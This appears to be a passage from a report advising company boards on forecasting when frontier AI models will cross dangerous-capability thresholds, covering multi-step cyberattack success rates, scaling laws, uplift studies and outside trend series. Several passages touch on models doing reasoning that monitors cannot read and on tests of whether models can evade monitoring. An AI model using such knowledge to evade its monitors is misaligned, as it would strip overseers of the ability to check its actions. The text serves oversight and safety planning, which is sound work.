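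In a second experiment, the researchers partly reset a small language model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least as well as guessing. Answering exam questions in the right format is far from a dangerous ability, but a frontier company usually trains each large model only once, so it sees only one of the possible outcomes. For an ability of this kind, a forecast would need to give the probability that the next model has it as well as a date.

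The largest survey of public models, a study by Sun and Wang described by Berti and colleagues, covered more than 5,000 models and 12 benchmarks. Average scores changed gradually with model size on every benchmark. But averaging over models with different designs would smooth out jumps that each design made at a different size, so this is weaker evidence against jumps than it sounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still can't reliably tell which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in a model's internal workings.

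### Why steady progress can look like a jump

When a harmful task has many steps, smooth improvement on each step can produce a jump in how often a model completes the whole task. Completing the whole task is what matters for harm, so for a board, much of the disagreement over gradual progress and jumps disappears. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time, since 0.9^32 ≈ 0.03. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%.

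Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same arithmetic into a formula for the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, if it succeeds at each step with probability p:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a task requires every step to succeed and steps fail independently, a model that is 90% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 95% reliability the task can be about 14 steps long, and at 99% about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, can therefore double at a steady rate while its success on one particular long task rises suddenly.

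The table follows an invented model series whose error rate per step halves every four months:

| Month | Chance of failing a step | Average steps completed before a failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10% | 9 | 3% |
| 8 | 5% | 15 | 19% |
| 12 | 2.5% | 22 | 44% |
| 16 | 1.25% | 26 | 67% |

If testers made ten attempts in month 4, there would be about a 70% chance that all ten would fail. Directors who saw only full successes would probably see none in the first two rounds, then about two in ten, then four or five in ten. The average number of steps completed would already have more than doubled between the first two rounds.

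AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a network attack with 32 steps. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early version of that model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, never finished but averaged 16 steps. If you counted only full successes, a new ability would have seemed to appear in April, although the previous model already got halfway on average.

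The simple formula fits these results only roughly. Under the formula, a model that averages 16 steps has a 4.7% chance of failing at each step and a 21% chance of finishing. For a model that averages 22 steps, those chances are 2.4% and 46%. Both models finished less often than the formula predicts. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, but the later steps may also be harder.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that a model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent with a task that needs no planning, in which models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but their accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in their context made new ones more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but models that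 reasoned before answering did not.

*h1* (2025), a study of chained school mathematics problems, found an even bigger departure from the formula. A model trained only on single problems solved 87% of them but just 37% of chains of two, while the formula, which assumes independent errors, predicts 75%. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes do better than the formula predicts. The formula therefore explains why jumps happen, but a company should check it against real runs before using it to calculate when a model will cross a danger threshold.

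Companies should plot the number of steps completed alongside the rate of full success. Step counts are more meaningful than counts of correct tokens because an attacker needs to complete each step. But they still fail as a warning if a single step is beyond the model. On AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack the industrial part. Testers can learn more by starting some runs past the obstacle to measure the later steps separately.

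### The Mythos Preview jump

Mythos Preview also stood out on much broader measures. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic measured this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models had stayed close to a straight line.

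*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 analysis of the jump, uses Anthropic's chart to estimate a gain of 7 or 8 points since Opus 4.6. The earlier trend was about 15.7 points a year, so Anthropic had made five or six months' progress in two months, putting the model three or four months ahead of trend.

The analysis takes its title from a different calculation. By one of Anthropic's estimates, progress since Opus 4.6 had been 4.28 times as fast as before, so two months at the new pace equal 8.6 months at the old one. That estimate depends on a slope fitted to very few models, so it is safer to say that two months brought five or more months of progress at the old pace than to say they brought over eight.

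At the time, it was unclear whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend line. In late May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. These results only weakly favour a one-off. Leaks suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models, and a smaller model that stays on the old trend line doesn't show where the next large one will land. Mythos 5, released in June, is more relevant, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes its gains on cyber benchmarks as modest.

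The main evidence for a faster trend came from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 was on par with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two companies moved above the old trend in the same spring, which makes a fluke at Anthropic less likely. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics played down Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 did about as well, and that may be a fair reply to claims that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous. Both models also beat AISI's cyber trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new trend.

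Later results rule out the most extreme possibility, that time horizons would double every month after Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered this unlikely but calculated that it would put time horizons above 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was far lower, at about a working week. But METR also found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so Mythos Preview was probably a jump above a trend that was already accelerating.

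Directors may not need to settle this kind of dispute if the threshold is close. The table compares a one-off jump of four months with a halving of the doubling time, starting from a doubling time of four months:

| | Lead time, threshold 3 doublings away | Lead time, threshold 10 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 12 months | 40 months |
| One-off jump | 8 months | 36 months |
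| Doubling time halves | 6 months | 20 months |
| Both | 4 months | 18 months |

With three doublings left, the projected date shifts by only two months depending on whether progress made a one-off jump or moved to a faster trend. Either would be a reason to start work on safeguards at once. The distinction matters much more for long-range planning.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

An earlier break in the trend is easier to judge because more models have been released since. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for faster progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the results available at a given date and checked how well each predicted later results, then added one more result and repeated the process. This is a better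 test than comparing how closely the curves fit past results, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions on those three, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which companies began to release in 2024. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump to a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate.

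WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest change could be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so companies can train models by rewarding correct answers. The same speed-up is therefore more likely for cyberattacks, which also give quick feedback, than for biological work.

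Sinha and colleagues' running-total task suggests how much reasoning alone can improve performance. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not complete four steps in one go, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 completed more than 100, an increase of more than four doublings. Nobody could have predicted this increase from a trend line through models that answered immediately, although a test that let the older model reason might have narrowed the gap.

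### Forecasting an ability during training

Comparing finished models leaves long gaps between results, but a company might get warning of some jumps by looking inside a model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction, the ability to recognize a sequence that has appeared before and continue it in the same way. Before models learn induction, they usually develop a simpler component that attends to the previous token. Howe used the appearance of that component as a warning that induction was coming.

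The main experiment trained 30 small models with identical settings but different random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. The alarms went off in almost exactly the order in which the models learned induction. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. Howe also used half the models to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and the other 15 all learned induction within their ranges.

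Howe then set the rule in advance and applied it to new models. It was right for all 10 models with a wider design and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size, two basic training settings, more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the training step of the alarm. This version was right for all five models in a third blind test.

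To check for false alarms, Howe trained 33 models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. An alarm that combined the internal component with a small improvement in behaviour never went off for these models. But in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the component alone gave a false alarm on all ten models that could not learn induction.

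These experiments were run under very different conditions from those at a frontier company. Howe used a single consumer graphics card, two-layer models and one harmless ability whose precursor researchers already knew. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor inside the model. Frontier companies also don't have dozens of copies of a training run, or versions that cannot learn the ability, to measure false alarms against. In public checkpoints from three families of somewhat larger models, the precursor did appear before the ability, but the checkpoints were too few and too far apart to test the timing.

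Even if the method worked at full scale, it would give little warning. With Howe's ratio, the alarm for an ability that appeared on day 60 of a training run would go off around day 50. Ten days would be enough to restrict access to the model or pause the run, but not to build safeguards that take months. An internal alarm of this kind could complement a trend across models but not replace it.

### Which jumps would directors see coming?

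A trend gives useful warning of a jump that comes from many small improvements if testers record partial success. This probably applies to much of the danger from long cyberattacks, because progress on individual steps is visible well before a model can complete the whole attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump persists with other metrics, task subsets and prompts. If the jump disappears, the company can extrapolate from the smoother measure instead.

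Trends in test results give a weaker warning when a model lacks only one skill needed for a dangerous task. Testers may know that the model has all the other skills, and directors should know this too, but testers can't predict from the trend when the model will gain the last one. Where success depends partly on chance in training, a company can at best estimate the probability that a model will succeed.

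A new training method or a much larger model is the hardest case, because earlier results come from models made differently. But the company knows about the change in advance, so it can try to predict the results before training starts and tell directors that the lead time estimated from the old trend may be too long. Waiting for two or three more models to confirm a new trend would use up much of the warning time.

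The company can also check whether its plans allow for another jump like Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's safeguards took at least seven months to build. If the company's also take seven, a 12-month lead time leaves five months to spare, and a model that arrived four months ahead of trend would reduce that to one.

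## Can results be predicted before a model is trained?

A company that plans a much larger model or a new training method can try to predict the model's abilities before training starts. It first uses the planned computing power to estimate how well the model will predict text, then uses that estimate to predict the model's general ability, and then its score on a dangerous task. Companies can do the first step accurately, but the errors grow with each later step. A forecast made before training can justify moving the expected crossing date, but rarely justifies narrowing the range around it.

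### From computing power to loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40% at a loss of 0.91 and about 47% at a loss of 0.76.

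As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, loss falls along a predictable curve as companies increase model size, data and compute. A simple version of the curve is:

loss = E + k/C^α

C is the training compute, and E is the loss that no amount of compute would get below. The company finds E, k and α by fitting the curve to small training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of this method, an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

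Small errors in the fit can matter a lot. Two curves with different floors might match the small runs equally well, but predict losses of 0.78 and 0.81 for the full-sized model. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91 and reports that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The 0.03 difference between the two predictions is a fifth of the difference between those two models.

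Each curve also applies only to one training recipe. Better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with less compute, which is why Epoch AI estimates the contributions of compute and software separately. Outsiders have trouble applying a curve because they often know neither the recipe nor the compute. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. A company can avoid most of this error for its own models by using the new recipe in the small runs.

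### From loss to general ability

The best public estimate of how loss relates to general ability comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of 19 reasoning models with public weights. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each one's loss before its later training, then fitted a straight-line relation:

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

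Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The typical error was therefore about 32% of the scores' standard deviation (√0.10 ≈ 0.32). If the scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, the typical error would be 2.5 points, or a little over two months of progress at the rate Ivanov found for the best open models. The error would probably be larger for a new model, because Ivanov calculated the R² on the same models used to fit the line.

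The release date matters because newer models score higher than older ones with the same loss. Ivanov found that ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress did not come from lower loss. If a company predicted the score of next year's model from loss alone, using this year's relation between loss and score, its prediction would be too low by about six months of progress.

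Much of this extra progress comes from reinforcement learning, which companies apply after pretraining. The loss that scaling laws predict does not include it. Faisal gives these figures from Anthropic, which scored OpenAI's models on its own version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

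GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. At the frontier's recent pace, a gain of that size takes more than a year. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored well below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Compute used at run time further weakens the link between loss and capability. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, but OpenAI points out that this does not lower its perplexity. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they do with a large token budget, such as the one that lengthened horizons sevenfold on AISI's cyber tasks. A forecast made before training has to specify how much reinforcement learning the company plans and what token budget the model will have in the test. The company may have to revise the forecast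 if either changes.

### Predicting agent scores from simpler tests

A company can skip the first two steps by predicting a hard test from easier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with about 100 public models and trained none of their own. They found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences in the models' benchmark scores. Within a family of models, each ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though some families got more ability from the same compute than others. Scores on a harder task then followed an S-shaped curve:

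score = σ(w × ability + b)

Ruan and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the results of weaker models and used them to predict the results of stronger ones. They could accurately predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks from tests that involved no agents. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly also followed smooth curves.

Because the curve is S-shaped, an error in the ability estimate changes the predicted score a lot in the middle of the curve but hardly at all near the bottom or top. Predictions about long attacks are also sensitive, because a small error in the predicted reliability per step becomes a large error in the chance of completing the whole attack. The method also assumes that the relation between easy and hard tests stays the same for new models. A company that trains its next model heavily on agent work could break that relation, because the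 agent score would rise more than the scores on simpler tests suggest.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict a model's benchmark score. Some predicted it directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a measure of general ability. The researchers tested the methods on 38 past models, using earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. For frontier agents, they then chose a two-step method that used a model's release date to predict its rating in human comparisons of chatbots, and used that rating to predict its benchmark score.

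Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, at the start of 2026, and that agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. With a 33-point difference between the two, an error about elicitation could outweigh most errors in the trend itself. The best published score at the time was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was slightly too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because it left out recent gains from run-time compute. This close to the test's ceiling, however, the six-point gap may reflect faulty tasks as much as slower progress.

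The same study also includes forecasts for Cybench, whose tasks are closer to a dangerous capability. A company would still have to decide which score corresponds to its threshold.

### Predicting how much a model helps people

Thresholds for biological weapons concern what people can do with a model's help, so the forecast needs another step. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting this help from benchmark scores. Studies with human participants can take months, while new models appear much more often. Vaccaro and colleagues would fit a regression to the studies that already exist:

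U = β1 × benchmark 1 + β2 × benchmark 2 + …

U is the uplift ratio, people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. Each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point rise in its benchmark. The company would use the regression for minor new versions and run a human study only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted this regression, so nobody knows its error. They probably collected too little data to fit it well. Of the nine public studies of harmful tasks they list, only five report an uplift ratio, and four of the nine give no sample size. The five studies report nine ratios in total, covering different tasks. A regression with several benchmarks could fit nine points closely just because it has so many adjustable numbers.

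The ratios also vary between trials of the same model. In one Anthropic trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised people's scores for drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon by a factor of 2.1. In a later trial with a similar task, its factor was 1.5 and the newer Opus 4's was 2.5. Sonnet's factor therefore differed by 0.6 between trials, more than half the gap of 1.0 between the two models in the later trial.

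A ratio can also hit a ceiling. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 essay that forecasts when models will cross biological thresholds, describes Epoch AI's objection to the later trial. Anthropic had set its limit at a fivefold uplift, but people without the model scored 25%, so reaching the limit would have required a score of 125%. No model could have reached it unless the scale went above 100%. If people without the model score zero, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning in itself, but it cannot be included in a regression.

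Researchers also can't ethically run the dangerous task, so they use a safer one that resembles it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it predicts results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. A substitute that barely met that threshold would leave about three quarters of the variation unexplained. For now, the regression might help a company decide when to run another human study, but it could not support a forecast of when a model will cross a dangerous-capability threshold.

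### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026, two companies disputed how much a model's loss reveals. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own loss figures as a start. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

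Perplexity has advantages as an indicator for a board. It does not saturate, as a set of tasks does when models pass them all. It does not depend on tools, prompts or the model's written reasoning. A company also knows a model's loss before it starts reinforcement learning, and therefore before most tests of dangerous abilities.

Directors who had watched the loss of OpenAI's models would have missed most of the progress of the past few years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, from the year before, yet it was one of the two models that beat AISI's cyber trend in the spring. Loss then fell steeply up to GPT-6.2, so it would have given directors a strong signal in 2026 but none when reasoning models arrived.

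Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. The company used little test text and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, changed how it splits text into tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that the text was code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov's results suggest that the choice of text matters little, because the open models' losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated. However, Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models, so the same may not be true of them.

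Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and also published its loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrate the main drawback, since a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. Directors mostly need the maximum to judge how soon a model might cross a threshold.

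*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that a limit would lead developers to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would combine a score for the finished model, such as the ECI, with tests of whether the model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

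Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four that he named himself:

- Companies' losses are hard to compare.
- A loss figure does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
- Progress outside pretraining does not show up in it.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They still favour a limit on perplexity as one part of a larger scheme. Based on Ivanov's estimate, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the results from open models carried over to the frontier. Companies that could then improve their models only through later training might put more into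 it than they do now.

The two companies disagree more about limits than about forecasting. Both treat loss as useful evidence of how strong a pretrained model is, but neither has shown that it predicts which dangerous abilities a model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has now predicted further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Others can check this prediction, though it is not very specific.

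### Forecasts that ran too slow

One of the worst failed predictions was based on a model's loss. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explained a method that used loss to estimate how much text a model could write before a judge could tell it from a person's writing. Combined with a scaling law, the method implied that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's GDP. Less than three years later, OpenAI had a model doing original mathematics. The scaling law may have been fine, but the method wrongly treated writing indistinguishable from a scientist's as the test, when a model can do good science in prose that is easy to recognise as a machine's. The method also assumed a scaled-up version of GPT, without the later training that turned such models into capable agents.

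Experts who used no formula also expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, and their predictions were years too late. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the troubleshooting test, against 22.1% for expert virologists in their own specialities, and outperformed 94% of them.

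That error affected the experts' estimates of risk as well. They put the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached the milestone. Anyone who relied on the lower figure because the milestone seemed distant was, by the experts' own estimates, understating the risk by a factor of five. A board could make the same mistake if it bases its safeguards on a forecast that nobody checks against new results.

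Forecasters have also underestimated what models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters because monitors rely on reading that reasoning. Researchers' median forecast for the 50% time horizon without written reasoning was 7 minutes by 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. That estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all. When they left out those 10 sets instead, the estimate was about 9 minutes, still above the forecast.

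Loss might have given some warning of this miss. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity reliably improves what models can do without written reasoning. The loss of OpenAI's models had been nearly flat for almost three years, so a trend based on models from that period would miss the effect of the steep fall that followed. A reported change in Astra's architecture may have added to the jump. OpenAI has published how this kind of horizon varies with loss, and draganover wants other companies to do the same.

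Most of these forecasts relied on a rate of progress that was about to increase. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two years before. Someone who extended the earlier rate would have predicted only about half the actual gain.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Of Ajeya Cotra's 2026 forecasts, the January one was too low and the revised one was too high. On Planned Obsolescence, she recalls that the 20th and 80th percentiles of her January forecast were about 15 and 40 hours. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, at the top of that range. She had stronger evidence for revising the forecast than a single noisy estimate, since Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each.

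Cotra was right that progress had sped up, but she overcorrected, at least on the new suite's tasks. A forecaster who has just been surprised may be tempted to assume that progress will continue at the pace of the latest jump.

*AI and Biological Risk* may also have predicted one development too early. Its median date for models that can help experts develop novel biological weapons was late 2026, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic judged in November that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed its threshold for such weapons. This is weak evidence of an error, because a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date and the judgement is hard to make. The essay's method is more informative. Because there were hardly any tests of how much models help experts, it used METR's time horizon instead, reasoning that a model might be capable enough once it could reliably do eight-hour tasks. It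 expected the 50% horizon to reach eight hours around April 2026, but models reached it by February. General ability therefore arrived early, while the dangerous ability had apparently not arrived by November, so the weak step in the prediction was inferring the second from the first.

Misses in time-horizon forecasts are easy to compare when converted into doublings:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Miss |
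|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and Biological Risk*, 2025 | about 6.5 hours in February 2026, on its assumed trend | about 12 hours | 0.9 doublings too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | 0.7 doublings too low |
| Cotra, revised | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | at least 1.3 doublings too high |
| Reasoning without written steps | 7 minutes by 2028 | 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 | 1.1 to 2.5 doublings too low |

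The four forecasts typically missed by about one doubling. Ordinary errors may be smaller, because the sample is small and people remember bad forecasts better than good ones. But all four were made less than about two years ahead, the period a board would care about, by people who follow the subject closely.

### How much should the range change?

In the example series, three four-month doublings remain before the 128-hour threshold, so the central lead time is 12 months. The 95% range of 7 to 20 months leaves out any change in the trend. A company without a forecasting record of its own could allow for such a change by adding a standard deviation of one doubling, in line with the misses above. One doubling is 33% of the three that remain:

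√(17² + 21² + 33²) ≈ 43%

On a logarithmic scale, this gives a factor of about 2.3 either way, so the 95% range becomes roughly 5 to 28 months. The central estimate stays at 12 months, even though most past forecasts were too slow, because a company that uses a recent doubling time has already included much of the acceleration. Correcting for it again could repeat the mistake in Cotra's revision.

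A specific prediction about the next model is a better reason to move the central estimate. Suppose the company will finish that model in four months. Extrapolating the trend gives a horizon of 32 hours, but the company's researchers predict 64 hours because small training runs suggest an unusually low loss. If past forecasts of both kinds missed by about one doubling, they deserve equal weight. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 45 hours, 1.5 doublings short of the threshold. At four months per doubling, the central lead time is 4 + 1.5 × 4 = 10 months, and the same factor of 2.3 gives a range of about 4 to 23 months. The range is not narrowed, as it normally would be when averaging two forecasts, because both depend on how earlier models behaved and their errors may be correlated.

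The company should not move the date later just because it predicts an ordinary loss. o3 was more than a year's progress ahead of GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. If the company plans a large increase in reinforcement learning and can't predict its effect, it should give directors a wider range of dates, especially at the early end. For a threshold based on how much a model helps people make biological weapons, the links are too weak to justify moving the date by a stated number of months. The company should respond to a high prediction by scheduling a human study.

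The company can improve its forecast as it trains the model. Once pretraining ends, it can replace the predicted loss with the measured one, leaving the effects of later training and run-time compute as the main unknowns. It should record its prediction at each stage and compare it with the finished model's results. After five or six models, it could estimate its forecast error from its own record instead of borrowing an estimate of one doubling from elsewhere.

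## Which outside trend data can a company check itself against?

A company needs results from several models before it can judge its own forecasts. Until then, it can compare its results with a reference series, meaning a capability trend that an outside body publishes. If the company's models seem to improve much faster or slower than everyone else's, either its progress is unusual or its tests are flawed. A reference series also gets new data between the company's releases. If rivals' models improve sharply during a six-month gap, the company's next model may well do the same.

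Outside figures also give directors a number that management did not produce and cannot adjust by choosing convenient assumptions. Directors will probably have to ask for the comparison, because companies rarely respond in public to what outside testers find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of 179 significant safety findings about frontier models (86%), though some companies may have responded privately.

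### AISI's cyber time horizon

For a cyber threshold, the most relevant public series is the time horizon that AISI estimates from its narrow cyber tasks. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, such as a website. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

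AISI's estimate of the doubling time changed greatly within a few months. The last column gives the lead time for a threshold three doublings away:

| AISI's estimate | Doubling time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 24 months |
| February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| February 2026, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 12 to 15 months |

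A company that had used the November figure would have lost ten months of lead time in one revision. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of two years of testing, gave eight months as the slow end of the estimate and warned against treating the results as a forecast. The February figure may be shorter partly because it leaves out the slower years before reasoning models.

The narrow range in the last row is good evidence that 4.7 months described recent progress well, but it could not show whether that pace would last. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trend lines.

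AISI's later results also point to fast progress but are harder to convert into a doubling time. In July, it found a much steeper trend with larger token budgets, but the best models could already do the longest tasks in the suite it used. On December 1, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, as Constantin reports, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. Going from never solving one network to always solving it could reflect a modest gain on a few difficult steps or a very large general gain.

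AISI also records how many steps models complete on its two older networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this measure. Step counts are a useful second series, but they depend heavily on what those networks contain.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, produced a separate cyber series using METR's method and working with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. For METR's software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, at 80% reliability and excluding Mythos Preview. A company's measured doubling time of four months would be slightly faster than the recent figures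 but broadly in line with them. A company that measured eight months should check its elicitation before telling directors that they have more time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI, Epoch AI's index of general ability, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Individual benchmarks saturate, and different models have often been tested on different ones. Epoch AI addresses both problems by using models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, so a model tested only on the second gets more credit for a score of 30% than it would for the same score on the first.

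Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (model's ECI − benchmark's difficulty))

A model should score 50% when its ECI equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
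| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

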